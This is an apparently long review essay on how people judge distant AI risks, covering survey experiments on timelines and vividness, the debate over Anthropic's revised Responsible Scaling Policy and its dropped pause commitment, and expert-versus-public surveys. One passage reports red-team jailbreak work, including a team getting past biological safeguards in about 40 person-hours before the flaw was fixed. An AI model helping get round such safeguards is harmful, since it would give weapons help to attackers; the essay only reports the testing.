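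These participants had done dangerous work, so they are a better guide to an AI developer's staff than students who imagine locking a door. But the studies compared abstract and concrete views of a workplace and treated the delay of months or years as background. To conclude that delay causes neglect, one would also have to show that delay makes employees think abstractly, and the large replication by Calderon and colleagues found almost no such effect. The studies better support a more modest conclusion, that staff take a danger more seriously when they have a specific place and specific people in mind. A developer could apply this at any time, for example by having the engineers who set a monitoring budget work through one detailed case of misuse.

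### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In the AI experiment closest to this question, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang changed the date in a forecast about jobs. They published it in *The Journal of Politics*. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the paper's abstract, and UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the procedure.

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to make it possible to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Depending on the group, they read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when automation would take over their own job and other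 people's jobs, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about job loss. They also rated policies such as universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody), job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they increase support for universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but had the same policy preferences. Of the three forecast dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced states at one point in its article that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious, but this conflicts with the paper's abstract and the article's own account of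 the 2060 result.

The 2060 forecast was the only one that clearly worried people, although simple discounting predicts that it would worry them least. A respondent who was 30 at the time will be about 66 in 2060, so much of the sample will have retired by then.

The experiment does not show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups hardly differ. Showing that 2060 was more worrying than 2026 would require a significant difference between those two groups.

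Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible than claims of imminent disruption. This is plausible, because a reader in March 2024 could look around a hospital or school and doubt that AI could replace its nurses or teachers within two years, but could not check a forecast for 2060 this way. However, the researchers acknowledge that the experiment did not test how credible people found each forecast.

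Some evidence counts against their suggestion. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median US adult expects AI to become general, then shortly afterwards to reach human-level and then superhuman intelligence. The public seems to expect all this soon. People who expect this should not find 2030 hard to believe. However, the survey did not define these terms, and a person can expect "general" AI soon without expecting it to replace nurses.

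A further difficulty, which matters more for the neglect view, is that the forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen. UC Merced reports that some respondents predicted automation somewhat sooner, but that the timelines did not meaningfully alter their views. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people respond to hearing a date, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond if they believed it.

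For the illustrative discounter with k = 0.1, a forecast that moved the expected date from 36 years away to two would raise the weight of the harm from 22 to 83. A forecast that moved it from 20 years away to 18 would raise the weight only from 33 to 36. An experiment could easily miss such a small change even if people discount the future heavily. Menon and Zhang's result is therefore stronger evidence against the campaigners' strategy than against the theory of discounting behind it.

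If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of dates, but the experiment could not reliably detect an effect much smaller than 0.16 standard deviations.

All the policies in the experiment concerned jobs or AI research, and none was a safeguard on an AI system. Universal basic income and retraining help people after they lose their jobs, so a government can wait to introduce them until unemployment starts to rise. A developer, however, has to secure its model weights before someone steals them. Somebody could therefore see no hurry about basic income and still want strong security early. Limits on automation are closer to restrictions on AI, but people may support or oppose them for economic reasons unrelated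 to dangerous models.

Even so, Menon and Zhang place their result in a larger literature which finds that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. Anyone who expects shorter AI timelines to increase support for safety measures would need evidence that these measures are an exception.

### Catastrophe and present harms

Some critics worry instead that distant AI risks receive too much attention, and that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants respectively. All participants lived in the United States, except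 for half of those in the May experiment, who lived in the United Kingdom.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, describing either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed different judgements, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

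The table gives the effects of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale. The p-values are adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
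| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The only sign that it distracted them from immediate harms was a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of those harms in the second experiment, and this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment, and several other ratings of immediate harm went up. There is therefore little evidence that warnings about catastrophe make individuals care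 less about present harms.

Each participant in the study could rate every risk highly, but legislatures have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that the study leaves open questions about institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

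In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones, and rated existential harms as less likely within ten years. People could give these ratings without neglecting the future. AI systems already produce misinformation, so more of it within ten years is almost certain, while a person who expects a catastrophe in 25 years should rate one within ten as unlikely.

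The impact ratings are harder to explain, because participants rated existential and immediate harms about equally, although a threat to humanity's survival would affect far more people than a biased algorithm. Participants may not have taken the size of a catastrophe seriously, or the 1-to-10 scale may have left them no room, since someone who has given job losses a 9 can give extinction only one point more. These ratings offer some support for the neglect view, but they give no evidence that the date is the cause.

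### What people would act on

Worrying about a risk is different from acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The test, on 20 and 21 October 2025, used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

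Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues write as campaigners who want the public to demand regulation. They hope that rules such as independent audits and tests before release, adopted because of everyday harms, will later protect people from catastrophes too. This doesn't make their result wrong, since they take existential risk seriously themselves and had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they use the test to support a strategy they advocate, and its method suits a campaign better than a study of what people believe. Choosing between messages produces a ranking, and the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people if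 they saw it alone. The test also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or signed anything.

A preference for near dangers over distant ones does not explain the whole ranking. Messages about inequality and mental health also did poorly, although both can describe harm that is happening now. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though they concern a possible future attack. Wording can matter a great deal because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for its theme.

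Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of existential risk to other mechanisms: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. None of the mechanisms depends on when the harm is expected. A warning that everyone could die next year would still be a reminder of death, and might be a stronger one.

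In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents considered the use of AI less important than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Yet in various polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about humans losing control of AI. As in the Israeli climate study, people express concern about a risk when a researcher raises it, but give it low priority. The neglect may lie in that low priority, which surveys that measure only concern will miss.

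### Trust, credibility and vividness

If dates have little effect, something else must explain why people differ so much over AI safety measures, and trust is the explanation with the most survey evidence. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing down AI development and for banning some advanced AI, including general AI smarter than humans and data centres large enough to train it. Average support for each measure was above the midpoint of the scale. This is some evidence against the view that people neglect distant AI risks, because the bans concerned systems that did not exist, although respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban in a survey.

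Bullock and colleagues then estimated how strongly support was associated with trust and perceived risk, holding constant the other factors in the table and characteristics such as age and political orientation. The figures are in standard deviations, so people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher showed 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing down AI.

| | Support for slowing down AI | Support for bans |
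|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

People who trusted companies and their products saw less need for government to slow them down. Trust in government was associated with more support for slowing down AI, but only after Bullock and colleagues adjusted for the other kinds of trust. Without that adjustment, the correlation was almost zero (−0.05), because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies. Only one of the three questions used to measure trust in government was about trust. The others were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and can enforce the rules effectively, so the association may mean that people support regulation when they think it will work.

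Perceived risk had a stronger association with support than any kind of trust did. This can be reconciled with Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which forecasts raised worry without changing policy views, because the effect on policy views may have been too small to detect. If a forecast raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations and the link that Bullock and colleagues found were entirely causal, support for slowing down AI would rise by about 0.05, well below what the experiment could reliably detect. The true effect is probably smaller, since people who already want regulation may describe AI as risky for that reason.

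*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether respondents considered the planned EU rules appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Like the American survey, this one can show that the answers are related but not which came first.

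Experiments give better evidence about vividness. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's study of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which she led. Each participant read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim, and the other described the size of the problem with statistics. All the stories increased concern, but those about an individual increased it significantly more, and participants rated them as more vivid.

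The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only story about a hypothetical future event; the others came from news reports. So a future harm can worry people more than present ones if they can picture what it does to someone. But a nerve agent may just be more frightening than a deepfake, and one story is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

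Climate research offers similar evidence. Fletcher and colleagues describe a study by Sheppard and others in which Canadians became more motivated to change their behaviour after seeing computer-generated pictures of what climate change might do to their community. The pictures made the harm local and easy to imagine, but did not change when it was expected to happen.

Vividness has the best experimental evidence of the alternatives to dates, although the studies measured concern or motivation, not support for a safeguard. The evidence on trust is broader but correlational. Credibility has the least evidence, because Menon and Zhang only proposed it to explain their result. Nobody has compared any of these factors with dates in the same experiment, so the claim that they matter more than dates is reasonable but unproven. An experiment could test it by giving people a vivid or a statistical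 account of the same danger, dated to 2030 or 2060, and asking whether they would support a particular safeguard.

Opinion about AI can change even when a study doesn't give people a date for future AI risks. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has asked 11 American adults every day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the 30 days before the end of May 2026. Support seems to have risen until about April 2025 and then fallen by roughly one point per year.

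Support averaged 1.11 among people who said that most people can be trusted and 0.89 among those who said you can't be too careful. Willingness to take risks made a bigger difference than trust, with support rising by 0.2 for each point on a scale from 0 to 10. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in government.

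Jones's published figures stop before the AI security incidents of July to September 2026, but the survey continues to ask the same question, so researchers can compare answers from before and after the incidents. If support falls further, the reason will still be hard to identify, because a real incident makes a danger seem closer in time, makes it easier to picture, and gives people new reasons to distrust the companies involved.

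## Whether safety measures for future systems should be fixed in advance

People may also judge safety measures for future systems differently because they know less about those systems, and this is not necessarily a mistake. Nobody knows what a model in 2030 will be able to do or which safeguards will work on it, so developers writing their policies have to decide whether to promise specific safeguards now or choose them once they know more.

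Anthropic says that the governance of AI risks should be "iterative", and in February 2026 it dropped its implied promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic, defended the decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself and not the company. Many readers disagreed in the comments, including Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong. One commenter complained that the discussion ignored how much money Karnofsky and the company's chief executive stood to make. Readers cannot easily check Karnofsky's account of what happened inside the company, though they can still weigh his arguments.

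### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing later if whoever wrote it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they foresaw it badly.

Karnofsky thinks a badly chosen commitment can do several kinds of damage. It can keep safety staff from more useful tasks, because they do much of the work that a policy creates. Employees who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If a policy places a large burden on a company for a small gain in safety, people may also turn against safety policies in general. Karnofsky therefore wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He thinks companies that weigh these burdens will reduce risk more in the end, and he doesn't value profit for its own sake.

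Karnofsky's best example of a useful public goal is Anthropic's effort to make its models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) when users sought help with certain weapons. Teams across the company had to build classifier guards into its products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests the guards blocked, and make sure partners selling access to the models used the same guards. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very much like its policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

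Anthropic's goal for information security worked less well because employees disagreed about what it meant. Some thought it required protection against technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to the model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, and he suspects Anthropic would have met this weaker standard without its main new security control. He also worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

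The goals for more capable models were even harder to meet. Employees generally understood them to require protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the capabilities took longer to arrive.

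He concludes that targets work best when they are "ambitious but achievable", just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record. The unachievable goals had come from asking what would make risk low, which may require measures no company can take alone. Anthropic now presents such measures as recommendations for the whole industry. To set its own goals, it asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was possible.

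Unachievable goals can also distort risk assessment. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, because the opposite finding could have obliged Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result.

But poor foresight explains only part of the problem. Karnofsky concedes that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought companies could not secure their weights against states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, because he thought it useful to agree that such security was desirable and work out the rest later. Construal level theory, which describes people neglecting difficulty without thinking, does not account for this deliberate choice.

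### The grey zone

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed responsible scaling policies. It assumed that a developer would at some point know that its systems were dangerous and could tell governments so. In practice, the evidence was much less clear. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it.

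Suppose a rule requires a developer to pause unless it can show that risk is low. Governments and rivals may not act until somebody can show that risk is high. If nobody can show either, a company that follows the rule could pause for years while its competitors carry on. Karnofsky thinks such a company would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist" in the political climate of early 2026, and that its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and hire staff. He also thinks a leading company is more credible when it calls for everyone to stop than one that has already dropped out.

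A commenter called aysja draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, no company knows which model will prove destructive. Aysja finds it alarming that Anthropic responded by removing its red lines. The two sides disagree about who should carry the burden of proof. A pause rule puts it on the people who think a model is safe, while a flexible policy lets work continue until someone shows that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's experience is good evidence that the grey zone exists and that a pause in it would be expensive, but that doesn't establish who should carry the burden.

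### What a revisable promise is worth

Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. He cites an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had described the text and had not claimed it would stay the same.

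Habryka answers with the analogy of a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids it to pass on private messages. A week later the website changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and passes the messages on. The assurance described the policy accurately, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages. Habryka argues that, in the same way, whether Anthropic would pause depended on whether its leaders would think a pause was a good idea when the time came, a condition that was not in Anthropic's policy.

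Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and that revising it was difficult. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared. A process this slow binds a company to some extent, because the company cannot rewrite the rules in the week before a release. It offers less protection when the company can foresee a burden a year ahead.

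The critics also say that people relied on the promise, and according to aysja, some made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that this is probably partly true, but he has seen few details of who promised what to whom. Habryka recalls that when he warned people that China would steal the weights of any very powerful American model, some answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so prevention must be possible. If he remembers correctly, the commitment did harm by misleading people about what was feasible, including people with no connection to the company.

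Zvi Mowshowitz collects further complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In one exchange he quotes, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accuses Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas of Anthropic accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment, and admits that many employees, himself included, presented the commitments as more ironclad than they should have. But he believes the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely, and asks how they could have hurt its chances. The evidence on both sides comes from memory and a few quoted conversations, so it is unknown how much people relied on the commitments.

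Few critics want Anthropic to carry out a pointless pause just because it once promised to, and Zvi says essentially nobody does. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held to account. Someone may be right to break a promise they should have known they could not keep, and still deserve blame for making it. Without that blame, people would have little reason to trust the next promise.

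Flexibility also leaves the decision to the people who gain most from going ahead, at the time when they have most to gain. By then, competition may have reversed an earlier preference for pausing. As aysja points out, Anthropic relieved one source of pressure on its risk assessments by removing the threat of a pause, but the conflict between commercial success and safety will grow as models become more powerful. That conflict tempts staff under a fixed rule to find that a model has not crossed the threshold. A flexible policy lets them admit that it has, but they will then be tempted to decide that the benefits justify the risk. Karnofsky is probably right that flexibility makes honest reports easier to write, and those reports are valuable, but they do not reduce what a company gives up by choosing caution.

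### Promises that depend on rivals

If only cautious developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead, and the caution may leave everyone less safe. METR therefore suggested an escape clause in its 2023 proposal. A developer could continue if the risk from others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, such as lobbying for regulation. To do so, it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The embarrassment of admitting this would discourage developers from using the clause lightly.

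Anthropic at first limited its clause to an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund note that it later widened the clause to cover any case in which a rival was about to cross a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The wider clause relied on marginal risk, the danger one developer adds to what others already create. This reasoning can be sound for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Any one of them can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the total from ten points to eight.

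Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic has also changed its starting point. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The table simplifies this to two companies and leaves out the case of a clear lead. It shows the level of safeguards the first company ends up with.

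| What the rival does | Start strict, relax if the rival is lax | Start lax, tighten if the rival is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the same rule | Strict | Lax |
| Is always strict | Strict | Strict |
| Is always lax | Lax | Lax |
| Keeps its safeguards secret | Strict | Lax |

The starting point matters when the rival would have reciprocated, and when nobody can tell what the rival is doing. Secrecy is common, and Karnofsky himself says that companies know little about one another's safeguards or unreleased models. He sees this as a reason against promising to pause until rivals prove they are careful, because the promise could bind Anthropic to a burdensome step that nobody thinks useful.

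Karnofsky also believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If they would stay lax whatever Anthropic did, a strict starting point would achieve little. He declines to name these companies, which makes the claim hard to assess.

One commenter objects that Anthropic's promise to pause should be judged by its effect before a race begins. A pause may be useless once a race is under way, but a credible promise to pause might have helped prevent the race. The commenter compares this to nuclear deterrence, where retaliating after a first strike only adds to the destruction, but the threat of retaliation may prevent the strike. The comparison works only if rivals cared what Anthropic did, and the commenter is unsure that a credible promise would have changed their behaviour.

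### Keep the pause, use the escape clause, or drop it

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, compare three things Anthropic could have done about its pause commitment:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It would then have fallen behind other developers and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
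- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause to go ahead. This would have given it a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures, such as regular Risk Reports and a public Roadmap of safety goals.

They prefer the last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not follow. Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, and they still have serious concerns. Deploying a model in breach of a pause commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which the company admits that the risk is unacceptably high but explains why it is going ahead. Other companies may also follow Anthropic's retreat without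 publishing similar reports.

Their preference depends on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Someone who thought the old policy had a fair chance of causing a pause should find the last option much less attractive. That option also doesn't remove the temptation to play down marginal risk. Anthropic can still justify a decision partly on the grounds that the marginal risk is low, although its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

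Karnofsky considered a compromise in which Anthropic would write the new policy but hold it back until the company needed the escape clause. He doesn't think this would have been clearly wrong, but it would have given employees two incompatible plans to work from, and a last-minute switch would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Zvi, who is much more critical of the change, agrees that announcing it early was better.

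Anthropic could also have dropped the promise to pause and made more promises that it could keep. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. These ideas largely avoid Karnofsky's objection to rigid commitments, because a developer can promise a board vote on a future model without knowing which safeguards will work on it.

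### Where the two sides part

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous enough to require a pause. An unnecessary pause does 1 unit of harm, and going ahead when a pause was necessary does 10. A developer committed in advance to pausing does so unnecessarily 80% of the time, for an expected harm of 0.8. A developer free to choose never pauses unnecessarily, but under commercial pressure it pauses in only half of the dangerous cases, for an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.0. The fixed rule does better in this example, even though most of the pauses it requires are unnecessary.

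If the free developer would pause in 60% of the dangerous cases, both approaches would have the same expected loss, 0.8, and above 60% flexibility would do better. Flexibility also does better if rivals would cause most of the harm anyway. For example, if one company's pause would prevent only 3 of the 10 units of harm, the free developer's expected loss falls to 0.3. Karnofsky could be right to expect little from a pause by one company, and his critics could also be right to expect little from a company's judgement under pressure.

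They also disagree about how well anyone can predict the measures that will be needed. Thomas says that setting clear thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard, and Anthropic's failure to settle the size of the risk supports him. Unpredictability is a weaker explanation for the trouble with the security goals. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company could not protect its weights from states and would change the commitment before it came due. Karnofsky had similar doubts about feasibility, at least on short timelines. Uncertainty is a good reason to leave a threshold open, but not to promise something that informed people already thought impossible.

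People also disagree about whether a public promise with no fixed penalty for breaking it changes what a company does. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew its leaders had publicly declared certain goals. Missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, employees who discussed changing them often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

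This is useful evidence, but it comes from one of the people responsible for the policy. The work on jailbreaks also dates from when the company still promised to pause, so it isn't evidence of how well a goal works without such a promise. People also disagree about how much that work achieved. Habryka guessed that about ten hours would be enough to get past the safeguards on any model, but his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind that example replied that the team later got past the biological safeguards too, in about 40 person-hours, and that the flaw was then fixed.

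Zvi thought the penalty for breaking a commitment was that people would get angry. Karnofsky objects to the presumption that any loosening of a policy is dishonourable, and wants people to judge each change on its merits. But he also relies on embarrassment to make the new goals effective, and a company has little reason to be embarrassed if its audience forgives every revision. Anthropic says it may change its goals as it learns more, but will try not to lower them merely because it failed to meet them. Outsiders would often have to take the company's word for why it changed a goal.

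Zvi prefers to say that Anthropic "intends" to take its future safety measures. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever makes a long and costly pause.

A law could bind companies more firmly than their own promises do, because a company cannot rewrite a law and its rivals have to obey it too. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to companies. He and Hubinger say the case for these policies always depended on governments turning them into regulation. In early 2026 Karnofsky thought governments were not close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the European Union's code of practice already tells developers to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, and that laws in California and New York require them to follow their own safety frameworks. The two may disagree less than it appears, because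 if a company writes its own framework and can revise it, the company decides how much a duty to follow that framework requires.

Legislators can't foresee the right safeguards any better than developers can, and a mistake in a law may be harder to correct. To address this, Karnofsky proposes a system inspired by American drug regulation, in which developers would have to show that risks were low but could choose how. Lawmakers would fix the standard in advance but not the measures for meeting it. A developer in the grey zone could not meet that standard, so it would presumably have to wait. Karnofsky therefore accepts a burden of proof for the whole industry that he rejects for one company acting alone. This is consistent if a pause by one company is futile because of competition.

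Habryka would rather have rules that take effect at once, such as liability for harm caused by AI or a halt to building data centres, than rules that apply only once a threshold is reached. Karnofsky sees little political support for slowing AI development by any route, but he thinks governments find it easier to require what companies already do, which is one of his reasons for preferring achievable goals. Zvi objects that, by the same reasoning, companies that commit to less give legislators less to make compulsory.

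## How experts and the public differ in judging future AI and its safeguards

If a law required developers to show that risks were low, as Karnofsky proposes, somebody would still have to decide whether a safeguard for an unfamiliar system was good enough. Legislators would probably ask experts. Experts know more than the public about how AI systems work, but they have no experience of systems that don't exist yet, so their knowledge may help less than it seems. Two people can also disagree about a future safeguard because they expect the AI to arrive at different times or to do different things.

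### A model in 2034, with and without safeguards

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. In its safeguards experiment, both groups imagined a company's AI model in 2034 that seemed to have subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that model. Each person read one of three versions: the company had safeguards against painful experiences, it had none, or safeguards were not mentioned. They rated the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

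The table gives the average ratings, with the number of people in brackets. It leaves out those who answered "I don't know".

| What people read | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The company has safeguards | 0.54 (153) | 0.25 (240) |
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.52 (162) | 0.04 (225) |
| The company has no safeguards | −0.60 (164) | −0.70 (238) |

Researchers who read that the project had safeguards rated it 1.14 points higher than those who read that it had none. Among the public, the difference was 0.95 points. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the gap between these two effects between −0.15 and 0.53 points, so it may be due to chance. Researchers rated the project 0.29 points higher overall than the public did. The two groups therefore differed more clearly in their overall support for the project than in how much safeguards changed that support.

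People who read nothing about safeguards answered much like those who read that safeguards existed, with no statistically significant difference between the two versions. Perhaps people assume that a large company will have safeguards unless they hear otherwise. If so, a developer could gain as much support by staying silent as by describing its safeguards. But the version that didn't mention safeguards didn't mention pain either, so people may not have thought about the danger.

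No group judged a model that existed in 2024, so the experiment cannot show whether people value a safeguard more or less because the system is ten years away. Participants also read only that "safeguards" existed, not how they worked, so the researchers among them could not use their technical knowledge and were in much the same position as anyone else.

### Similar dates, different policies

The researchers and members of the public in this survey expected AI with subjective experience at about the same time, but they disagreed about what to do. In both groups, the median estimate of the year by which such AI was 50% likely was 2050. When all the forecasts were combined, there was no significant difference in timing between the groups.

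| Share who agree | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should pass regulation now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should never build AI with subjective experience | 17% | 41% |
| Such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

The last row suggests that these gaps arose because the public saw more danger in AI with subjective experience. Different forecasts of when such AI will arrive cannot easily explain them. The public was also more inclined to think it would never exist (a median chance of 25%, against 10% among researchers), which should have made new rules seem less urgent to them. However, people who already dislike AI might agree with all four statements, and the statement about safeguards did not specify whom they would protect.

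The researchers in this survey had all published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6% of those who received the invitation took part, and 78% worked in universities. They know how AI systems learn, but most probably have little experience protecting a commercial model from attackers.

A more recent survey finds larger differences in timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions). One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as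 human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but expected it in 2047.

Multiplying the experts' two medians gives 0.8 × 0.5, or about a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2050. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median of many people's combined forecasts can differ from the product of two medians. Still, a reader who overlooks the "if" in the forecast would conclude that AGI will probably exist by 2050, which is several years too early.

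The institute published no AGI date from the public, but it asked all three groups about software tasks. METR measures the length of a task an AI model can complete by how long human experts need for it. The median expert expected that by 2030 a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

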